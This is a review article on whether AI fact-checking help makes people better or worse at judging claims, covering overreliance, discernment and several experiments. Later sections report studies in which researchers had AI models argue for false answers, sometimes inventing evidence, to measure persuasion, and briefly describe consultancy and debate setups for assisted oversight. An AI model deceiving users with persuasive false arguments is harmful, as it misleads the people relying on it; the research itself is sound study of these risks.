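# Does AI assistance make people better or worse at telling true claims from false?

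## What it means to judge claims better with AI help

People now commonly use language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to check whether something is true. A user pastes in a headline, a photograph or a rumour about a medicine and gets back a verdict of true or false, usually with reasons and sometimes with links to evidence. ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025, and most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance, according to figures cited in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Psychologists who study misinformation, computer scientists who study how people use machines, and AI safety researchers all want to know how this help affects human judgment, but they often mean different things when they ask whether it helps.

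### Three questions

Suppose Ana, a retired teacher, receives health claims from relatives in a family chat and decides whether to believe each one. On her own, she is right about 65 times in 100. With help from a language model, she is right about 80 times, but she would be right 90 times if she simply copied the model's verdicts. After a year of checking every claim with the model, she spends a month without it and is right only 60 times in 100.

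Whether the AI has made Ana better at telling true claims from false depends on the measure. Her assisted accuracy, the share of judgments she gets right while the help is available, rose from 65% to 80%. Complementarity would require Ana and the model together to be more accurate than either alone, but the model is more accurate without her. Her unaided accuracy, the share she gets right without the AI, fell by five points. These numbers are invented. If she had read the model's reasons closely and learned from them, she might instead have scored 70% in the month without the app.

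These questions need different experiments. To measure a gain in assisted accuracy, researchers compare people who have the AI with similar people who lack it, or with the same people's earlier answers. To test complementarity, they also need the AI's own score on the same claims. To measure changes in unaided accuracy, they must take the AI away and give people new claims, ideally alongside a group that practised without AI, since practice alone may improve scores. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes bad reliance in a single judgment from a lasting habit of letting the system replace one's own thinking; either can occur without the other.

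### Discernment and response bias

A person can catch more false claims by believing less of everything. Researchers therefore separate discernment, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones, from response bias, which is a tendency to answer "true" or "false" regardless of the claim. The invented figures below show the share of headlines that a reader calls true.

| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | Discernment |
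|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| After a general warning about fake news | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
| After learning to tell them apart | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

The warning cut belief in both false and true headlines by 15 points. In a study that tested only false headlines, it would look like a success. On a test with equal numbers of true and false headlines, the reader's accuracy is 65% before and after the warning. In a news feed where nine headlines in ten are true, it drops from 69% to 57%.

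Real experiments have produced results close to the middle row. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) presented 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong with fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Nearly all the materials lowered belief in both false and true claims. The effects were mostly not significant in Hong Kong, and those in the United States were gone a week later. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, people who played an online game meant to train them against fake news became better at spotting it and more distrustful by almost the same amount, and their discernment did not improve significantly.

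Not everyone sees this pattern as a real drawback. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, cites a meta-analysis in which training people in advance to resist manipulation improved discernment overall. It also raises the possibility that some of the added scepticism is an artefact of test design.

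People are already fairly good at telling true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin (a little over one standard deviation). They were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (by about a third of a standard deviation), so there is more to gain from getting them to accept true news.

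Discernment and response bias can also change independently. In the same pooled data, people were more sceptical of news that favoured the other political side, but their discernment was about the same. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, time pressure lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6% because people became worse at telling true headlines from false, while their response bias did not change.

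Many studies compute the two quantities with signal detection theory, a method for describing how people pick a signal out of noise. Let H be the share of true claims that a person calls true and F the share of false claims that the person calls true, and let Z convert a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discernment, and a higher c means the person wants more evidence before answering "true". For the reader in the table, the warning barely changes d′ (0.78 before, 0.80 after) but raises c from −0.14 to 0.27.

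AI advice can shift people's criterion, or how much evidence they need before saying yes, even when accuracy scores don't show it. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people look at sets of sixteen words and decide whether a given theme was present. Some participants saw AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Those who knew more about the task shifted as much as the rest. Judging news is very different from this word puzzle, but the same shift could happen with any yes-or-no judgment.

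### How accuracy depends on the adviser

How well people do with an AI depends heavily on how often that AI is right. Call that share p. Then

assisted accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Suppose Ana judges 65% of claims correctly on her own, 85% when an AI gives her the right answer, and 30% when it gives her the wrong one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, her accuracy with its help is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 30 = 79.5%, which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, her accuracy is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 30 = 63%, and she would do better to ignore it. The AI's advice improves her accuracy only if it is right more than about 64% of the time.

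Complementarity is much harder to achieve. With these figures, the pair beats Ana only when p is above about 0.64 and beats the AI only when p is below about 0.67, so it beats both only in that narrow range. To improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, she would have to be far more selective about which verdicts she rejects. If she rejected only 4% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones, she would be right 90.4% of the time.

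Whether Ana's result counts as complementarity also depends on the definition. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the final decisions be better than the AI's alone. At p = 0.6, Ana would meet that definition, with 63% against the AI's 60%, even though the AI has made her worse.

Real data fit the same arithmetic. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, and half also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The extra detail raised people's accuracy from 69.8% to 74.7% when the AI was right and lowered it from 41.9% to 35.8% when the AI was wrong. By the formula, overall accuracy rose from 62.8% to 65.0%, a gain that fell just short of statistical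 significance. So people who saw the extra detail did slightly better overall but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, and both groups stayed well below the AI's own 75%. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same accuracy rates would have produced a small loss.

In some experiments, researchers make the AI wrong on purpose. An AI that is wrong half the time would lower Ana's accuracy to 57.5%, while one that is right 90% of the time would raise it. Such experiments are a good way to measure what happens when the AI is wrong, but a poor guide to the net effect of an AI with a different error rate.

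We also can't safely assume that the 85% and the 30% would stay the same with a different adviser. People tend to rely too much on machines that perform well and too little on those that perform badly, according to earlier work that Schoeffer and colleagues review. The claims that a very accurate AI still gets wrong may also be unusually hard.

How often people follow the advice doesn't determine how accurate their decisions are, either. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right on seven out of ten decisions and a person follows it on seven out of ten. The person could score 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which seven they follow.

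### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong and doing worse than one would have done alone. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right. Measuring either requires an estimate of how the person would have done alone on the same claims. Ana scores 30% when the AI's advice is wrong. If the AI errs mostly on difficult claims, on which she would have scored only 45% alone, the wrong advice lowered her score by 15 points. In that case, comparing her 30% with her usual 65% would overstate the loss as 35 points.

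Researchers do not all score these errors the same way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. In ten of them, any acceptance of wrong advice counted as overreliance, even if the person had already given the same wrong answer. Another ten looked only at cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

| First answer | AI's verdict | Final answer | Result |
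|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person took good advice |

This scheme is closer to the definition above, because the first answer serves as the baseline. But people may stick with an answer once they have given it, and outside the laboratory many look at the AI's answer before forming their own. The scheme also leaves out the harm that can occur when the AI agrees with a person's mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, underreliance was the more common error overall. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped, and bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the rate of underreliance rose to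 64.5%.

A person can have good judgment and still sometimes follow wrong advice. Suppose Ana judges 65% of true-or-false claims correctly, an AI judges 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 38% of claims, and the AI will be right in 83% of those disagreements. Ana should therefore go with the AI unless she has a specific reason to doubt its answer, even though this will mislead her in about one disagreement out of six. If the AI's accuracy were 60%, it would be right in only 45% of their disagreements, and she should keep her own answer.

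In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this kind of reasoning. They measure reliance as the probability that a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and call it overreliance only when that probability exceeds the rate that would be best for an ideal decision-maker with the same information. They then split the person's losses into those caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and those caused by following it on the wrong occasions.

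Their approach resolves a puzzle in the older scoring. At p = 0.9, Ana would raise her accuracy from 79.5% to 90% by always following the AI, so she follows it too little. Yet she accepts 70% of its wrong verdicts, and a researcher who looked only at those would report overreliance. The argument for following the AI depends on Ana knowing roughly how reliable it is. If its accuracy falls without her noticing, always following it will keep leading her to wrong answers.

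### Older research on taking advice

Psychologists studied advice from people and machines long before language models, and found that people can trust it too little or too much. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in all five, but people who had seen it make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it. Seeing a human make errors did not reduce their willingness to choose the human's forecasts in the same way. Other researchers found that people trusted computer advice too much, a pattern known as algorithm appreciation. Automation bias is the related habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Jones and colleagues point out that much of this work used bare numbers,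 yes-or-no cues or fixed explanations. A language model that can give arguments for its answer over several turns may affect people differently.

### Why assisted oversight depends on the answer

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings of their output, so if raters cannot tell good answers from bad, training may reward answers that merely look good. Assisted oversight uses AI to help people judge output they could not reliably check by themselves. The need for it has already arisen in fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI checker was 87.7% accurate on sentences written by Google's Gemini, while people working without it were 75.1% accurate.

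Researchers have tried several arrangements in which a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, must decide which answer is correct. With a critic, an AI points out flaws in an answer to the judge. In consultancy, which is a test condition, one AI argues for an assigned answer, which is usually wrong in half the cases. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one.

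## Single-session experiments with AI fact-checks

The simplest test of an AI fact-checker is to give people a set of claims, show some participants the AI's output, and compare how many claims each group judges correctly. Researchers have run such experiments since 2023, mostly online and in a single sitting. The most informative ones use a real AI's verdicts, including its mistakes. The two best known tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. Current models are far more accurate, so those results are outdated as a measure of AI fact-checking, but they still show how people respond to a checker that is often wrong or unsure.

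### ChatGPT's checks of political headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,159 people who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. About half the people said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. In both groups, some people saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's fact-check under every headline, some could click a button to reveal it, and some saw fact-checks that humans had prepared.

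The researchers had produced the AI checks in January 2023. They gave ChatGPT each headline once and asked, "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" Three of them then sorted the replies:

| | ChatGPT called it true | Unsure | ChatGPT called it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. If unsure replies count as wrong, it was right on 21 of 40 headlines, or 52.5%. People who saw no checks had a discernment of 39 points, which implies they were right about 70% of the time. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did worse on the true headlines because they were more recent and its training data may not have covered them.

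The researchers had predicted that the AI checks would improve discernment. They did not:

| Condition | Change in discernment, belief | Change in discernment, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's checks always shown | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT's checks optional | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Human checks always shown | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

None of the four changes with ChatGPT was statistically significant. When the checks were always shown, the 95% confidence interval for belief ran from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 0.9, which is consistent with a moderate harm but not with much benefit.

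The average combines several effects. ChatGPT called four of the 20 true headlines false. Belief in those four fell by 12.8 points, which lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. ChatGPT was unsure about two of the 20 false headlines. Belief in those two rose by 9.1 points, which raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points. These two effects account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment.

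The 18 correct "false" verdicts, which could have offset this, did not significantly reduce belief in the headlines they covered. The three correct "true" verdicts did not significantly raise belief either, but they made people 11.1 points more willing to share those headlines. People were also 9.8 points more willing to share the false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, which worked against that gain.

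It is not clear why an unsure reply made a false headline more believable. ChatGPT rejected 22 of the 40 headlines outright, so readers may have taken an unsure reply as a sign that a headline had passed the check, but the experiment did not test this.

The human checks also had little effect on belief in false headlines, but people who saw them believed true headlines 15.6 points more often. The human checks confirmed all 20 true headlines and ChatGPT confirmed three, which probably explains most of the difference in their effects.

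The human and AI fact-checks differed in more than who wrote them, so the experiment does not compare human and AI fact-checkers of similar quality. The human checks were always right, opened with a plain verdict and told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy. One of the researchers wrote the checks for the true headlines. Participants knew that ChatGPT had written the AI checks, but those who saw human checks were not told who had written them. The researchers also collected the human-check data in 2024, a year after the rest, because reviewers had asked for it. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned to see human checks or no checks, whereas assignment to the AI conditions was random.

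Another weakness is that the sample was probably more attentive than the average reader, because the analysis left out people who failed an attention check. The researchers hid a made-up headline about a yellow sky among the real ones and had told people beforehand to answer "Yes" to it. Between 50% and 67% of people failed this check in the seven groups with usable records.

### People who chose to see the checks

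People on social media usually choose whether to check a claim. In the optional condition, participants in the belief group opened an average of 22 of the 40 checks. Across the belief and sharing groups, about half of the participants opened nearly all the checks (37 on average), and the rest opened seven or eight.

DeVerna and colleagues compared belief in headlines whose checks people had opened with belief in headlines whose checks they had left closed:

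| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Difference in belief when people opened the check |
|---|---|
| False, called false | +29 points |
| False, unsure | +28 points |
| True, called false | −17 points |
| True, unsure | +6 points, not significant |
| True, called true | +7 points, barely significant |

The top row is very unlikely to mean that a correct "false" verdict makes people much more likely to believe a false headline, since the same verdicts had no significant effect on people who had to see them. People chose whether to open the checks, and those who did may already have been more inclined to believe headlines. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some had already made up their minds and wanted to confirm their view or see whether the AI was wrong. People were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share a headline if they had opened its check, whatever the verdict.

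The table does show that many people still believed a headline after reading a correct "false" verdict on it. People were randomly assigned to have either the button, which made the checks optional, or no checks at all, and discernment was almost the same in both groups.

### Explanations and search results

Someone who doubts a claim can also read the evidence directly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 paid online workers, 16 in each of five conditions, judged 20 claims each. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors had used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other people. Half the claims were true, and each took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to check.

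One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, as a stand-in for a search engine. A third saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, and a fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The last group saw two explanations side by side, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. GPT-3.5 had the same passages, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time, compared with 59.5% without them.

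| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | |

(The two approximate figures combine the accuracy for right and wrong verdicts, weighted by the AI's 78%.)

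People were about as accurate with explanations as with passages, and took less than half as long. But they clearly relied too much on the explanations. When an explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35%, worse than guessing and 14 points below that of people who had no help.

Whether explanations or passages help more depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 19 points when it was wrong. If those figures held for other models, explanations would beat passages only when the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right slightly more often than that, so average accuracy was nearly the same with either kind of help. With a more accurate model, explanations would help more than passages, although each of the model's mistakes might still mislead just as many people.

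No group did better than the AI alone, which scored 78%. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests they seldom noticed the errors. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

People who caught a wrong explanation often did so by spotting a contradiction in it. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called it false, then named a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. In 41% of the cases where people judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, they did so because they noticed a contradiction like this. A better model would contradict itself less often, which would take away one of the main clues people used.

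Showing people AI arguments for both sides of a claim reduced overreliance. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong. It fell from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right, because people had to work out which argument was sound instead of copying a verdict. GPT-3.5 could write a plausible case for a false claim, such as that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The supporting explanation repeated this as fact and the opposing one correctly put him fifth, so readers had two confident statements and no way to choose between them.

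By the same arithmetic, showing both sides beats a single explanation only if the AI is right less than about 60% of the time. Si and colleagues also found that showing both sides had no significant advantage over showing the passages. Sometimes the method worked because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the side it was given, so both explanations pointed to the same answer. Participants mentioned this agreement in 27% of the comments on how they had decided.

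Adding the passages to the explanation changed little. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy rose from 35% to 43%, but with so few people that difference could easily be chance. Each condition produced only about 70 judgments of claims with a wrong explanation, so all the figures in that column are rough.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar result from a study in which people checked AI-generated answers against source documents. Some had the full document, some had a tool that found relevant passages, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People given the passages did as well as those who read the full document, and worked faster. Those given the explanations were also quick, but they relied on them too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long. Jain and colleagues likewise found that raters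 did best when they saw evidence without a verdict.

### Reasons, evidence and statements of uncertainty

Designers hope that reasons, links to sources and statements of confidence will help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 people and eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, gave a verdict on each claim. The researchers picked the claims so that half of these verdicts were wrong.

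Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could click to read the two documents the model had used. One group also saw reasons for the verdict. Another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents. The third group instead saw a sentence that restated the verdict and the score. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

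| Type of explanation | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |
| All participants | 73% | 36% |

People told the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones fairly well, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used its verdicts. Those who read reasons for the uncertainty used both right and wrong verdicts least often, which looks more like general caution than better judgment. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

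The certainty score seems to have mattered more. People used the verdict 63% of the time when the score was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below. But each figure is based on only four claims, and the high-scoring claims may have differed from the low-scoring ones in other ways.

Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. People clicked on sources much less often in earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, where reading a source meant following a link to another website. Explanations partly replaced the evidence, as 83% of people without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them.

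Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people assess AI output critically. They may be right, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show what happens without it. The 36% rate of following wrong verdicts is well below the 65% in the experiment by Si and colleagues, but the two are hard to compare because people who doubted Qwen's verdict could ask for more research without penalty, whereas Si's participants had to answer true or false. Warren and colleagues added the option to ask for more research after a pilot study in which people concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI.

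Explanations may also make a system more pleasant to use without making its users more accurate. In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) had 406 crowdworkers and journalists assess news articles on a dashboard that showed an AI's rating of each article's truthfulness. One version gave only the rating. Another also highlighted emotional language and claims worth checking, and scored how easy the article was to read. The last gave written reasons, which humans had prepared, partly from the fact-checking site Snopes, to imitate what an ideal AI might write.

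People found both kinds of explanation more useful and easier to understand than the bare rating. Only 8% to 10% of those given explanations asked for more information about how the AI reached its rating, compared with 20% of those given none. Accuracy was already high with the bare rating, and it did not improve consistently with explanations. With written reasons, the median rose but results varied more between people, so some may have gained while others lost. The paper does not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so it can't show whether the written reasons increased overreliance.

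Journalists reacted much as crowdworkers did: in both groups, written reasons came with a higher median and a wider spread. Schmitt and colleagues don't report how many journalists took part or test the difference between the two groups, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether professional experience protects people from bad advice. Citing their own earlier study, they report that explanations can increase trust in an AI even when it is wrong, more so among lay people than experts.

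When participants said what else they wanted to know, they most often asked about the article's source. About 69% of the answers on how people usually judge a news story mentioned the source's reputation. Warren and colleagues had removed source names to keep familiarity from swaying people, and some participants tried to guess the sources from the style of the text or took statistics as a sign of reliability.

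### An experiment with a newer model

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) is the closest to a repeat of the headline experiment with a recent model. It reports two experiments with 705 people in the United States. Each person rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a live chatbot and then rated it again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, and could search the web.

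The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot by restricting which news outlets each version could search and telling each which outlook to adopt. Each participant used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second. The chatbot correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false headlines, depending on the version and the experiment.

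| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, which GPT-3.5's checks had mostly failed to do. Wrong verdicts on true headlines lowered trust about as much as correct ones raised it, but they were much rarer. In an estimate based on the first experiment, using the lowest accuracy of either chatbot and counting every inconclusive verdict as wrong, trust would still rise by about 0.55 points on the five-point scale for true headlines and fall by about 0.6 for false ones. The gap between them would widen by more than a point.

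Inconclusive verdicts generally lowered trust in headlines. Trust in false headlines fell by 0.49 in the first experiment and 0.66 in the second, whereas unsure replies from GPT-3.5 had made false headlines more believable. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 in the first experiment but rose by 0.19 in the second.

The chatbot's politics mattered little. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, when a true headline was politically distant from people, their trust in it rose less if they also saw the chatbot as politically distant. They found no such pattern for false headlines. When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

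He and colleagues offer three reasons why their results differ from those of DeVerna and colleagues: their model could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and their participants could question a live chatbot instead of reading a screenshot. The model's accuracy probably matters most. GPT-3.5, which DeVerna and colleagues used, confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so it rarely gave people a reason to believe a true one.

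The newer experiment is weaker in that it had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. Some of the change in trust may come from people reconsidering their first answer or doing what they thought the researchers expected. That could hardly explain why trust rose after one verdict and fell after another, but it could inflate the changes. Trusting a headline is also not quite the same as judging it to be true.

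The chatbots also had an advantage because the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the researchers had told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible. They could often find a published fact-check, which would not exist for a rumour that started an hour ago. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and found that even those with reasoning and web search needed carefully selected background material to check claims reliably. It did not measure how the models' verdicts affected people's beliefs.

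### Why people sometimes ignore good advice

People in the experiment by Si and colleagues followed wrong advice too readily, but in many other experiments people lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*. These included judgments about DeVerna and colleagues' headlines, medical images, online reviews and who would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time overall.

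When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, so they were only 14 percentage points more likely to switch for good advice than for bad. These pooled figures are partly estimates, because only five of the ten datasets had the same people judge the same cases with and without advice.

Whether participants had already formed their own answer may explain much of the difference. Si's participants judged obscure claims written to fool them, and many said they had no prior knowledge to check the explanation against. Someone who has already decided that a headline is false has a position to defend. This can't explain everything, because participants in He's study also gave a first rating and then moved by about a point. But they talked with a chatbot that cited sources, while the advice in many of Berger's datasets was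 only a prediction or a probability.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people were more likely to reject a chatbot's correct answer if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and more likely to accept it if they trusted chatbots or knew the topic.

Berger and colleagues propose a way around the problem in which the human and the AI judge each claim independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this procedure with the recorded judgments, and in all ten datasets it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. That might suit a newsroom or a hospital, but it is little use to someone checking a claim alone on their phone.

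When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, because people also tended to misjudge the cases the AI got wrong. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was usually right.

### Selected claims, flat fees and a single sitting

Nearly all these experiments used equal numbers of true and false claims, but most news that people see is true, so a "false" verdict would be wrong more often in everyday use. In the headline experiment, ChatGPT called 22 headlines false and was wrong about four of them, or 18%. If it checked 1,000 headlines, 900 of them true, at the same error rates, it would label 180 true headlines and 90 false ones as false, so two-thirds of its "false" verdicts would be wrong.

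The mix of true and false headlines also affects how much good checks help. The human checks raised discernment by 18 points, which is a gain of 9 points in accuracy on a balanced test. Since they worked mainly by making people believe true headlines, the gain would be about 14 points in a feed where nine headlines in ten were true. But people don't check everything in their feed. They probably check the claims they already doubt, which may be false more often than the rest, and an experiment that gives everyone the same list can't reproduce that choice.

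Participants also had little reason to care about the answers. Si, He and Warren all report paying people for their time, and none describes a reward for being right. Someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine might read the evidence much more closely, or might be more anxious and defer to the AI sooner, and these experiments don't show which is more likely.

Participants also had little time to learn how reliable the AI was. Someone who uses the same chatbot for months will sometimes find out that it was wrong and may adjust, or may stop checking after a long run of good answers. People have little chance to do either in a session of eight to forty claims where they aren't told the correct answers.

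All these results concern people's accuracy with AI help or their beliefs at the moment of judgment. He and colleagues asked for the second rating straight after the conversation, so they could not tell whether the change in trust would last. The effects that Hoes and colleagues measured in the United States faded within a week, and this change might too. None of these experiments measured unaided accuracy afterwards, so they don't show whether people learned anything from the AI.

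## Experiments with advisers that argue for false claims

To test how wrong advice affects people, researchers can take claims they know to be true or false, have an AI argue for the right answer on some and the wrong answer on others, and compare what people believe afterwards. The effect of a real AI fact-checker's mistakes is harder to study, because they often involve hard claims that people would have misjudged anyway. If researchers randomly choose which claims get the wrong argument, the difference in beliefs comes from the advice and not from the claims.

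Experiments with advisers that argue for false claims measure susceptibility, or how far a wrong argument sways people when they encounter one. They provide little evidence about everyday harm, because the researchers choose how often the adviser is wrong. In most of the experiments below, the researchers also told the AI to be persuasive and let it invent evidence. An honest system that makes a mistake might argue less forcefully. Research on assisted oversight uses much the same set-up, called consultancy.

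### Wrong explanations of headlines

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people in the United States rate 20 statements each, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). About half the people rated news headlines, and the rest rated trivia. After each rating, people saw AI feedback and could change their answer. Some saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and others saw the label with a reason. About half the feedback was wrong.

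The reasons came from GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. For each headline, the researchers had GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". They generated several versions, ranked them automatically and kept the best, so participants probably saw better arguments than GPT-3 usually produced.

Wrong explanations made people's ratings of headlines 14 percentage points less accurate than they were before any feedback. Accuracy here means how close a rating came to the truth, not the share of headlines people judged correctly.

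The comparison with bare labels shows how much the reasons added:

| Wrong feedback | Change in belief in false headlines | Change in belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Label with explanation | +1.03 | −2.44 |

These figures are points on the five-point scale and appear to compare wrong feedback with right feedback. The label alone produced about 70% of the shift in both columns. With trivia, wrong labels also shifted people's beliefs a lot, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and so need less convincing.

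Some of the wrong explanations were also illogical, meaning that the reason would not have supported the verdict even if true. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported it by writing that the organisation was launching a bus tour. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation had this flaw. The flaw made no significant difference for true headlines or trivia.

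False explanations changed people's ratings more than correct ones did. The researchers suggest that false explanations may be more novel or more emotional. A simpler reason is that most people already lean towards the right answer on news headlines, so correct explanations can't change their ratings as much.

People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against wrong explanations. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a wrong explanation, though they may have overrated their knowledge. The team later published the headline half of the experiment separately, as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), with the same main results.

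### AI and human persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested live conversation instead of written explanations. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions, including trivia and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, some chatted with another participant and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader, whether human or Claude, was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. An earlier version of the paper, with Philipp Schoenegger as first author, reports the same experiment.

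People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The others did better or worse depending on what their partner was arguing for:

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Another person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

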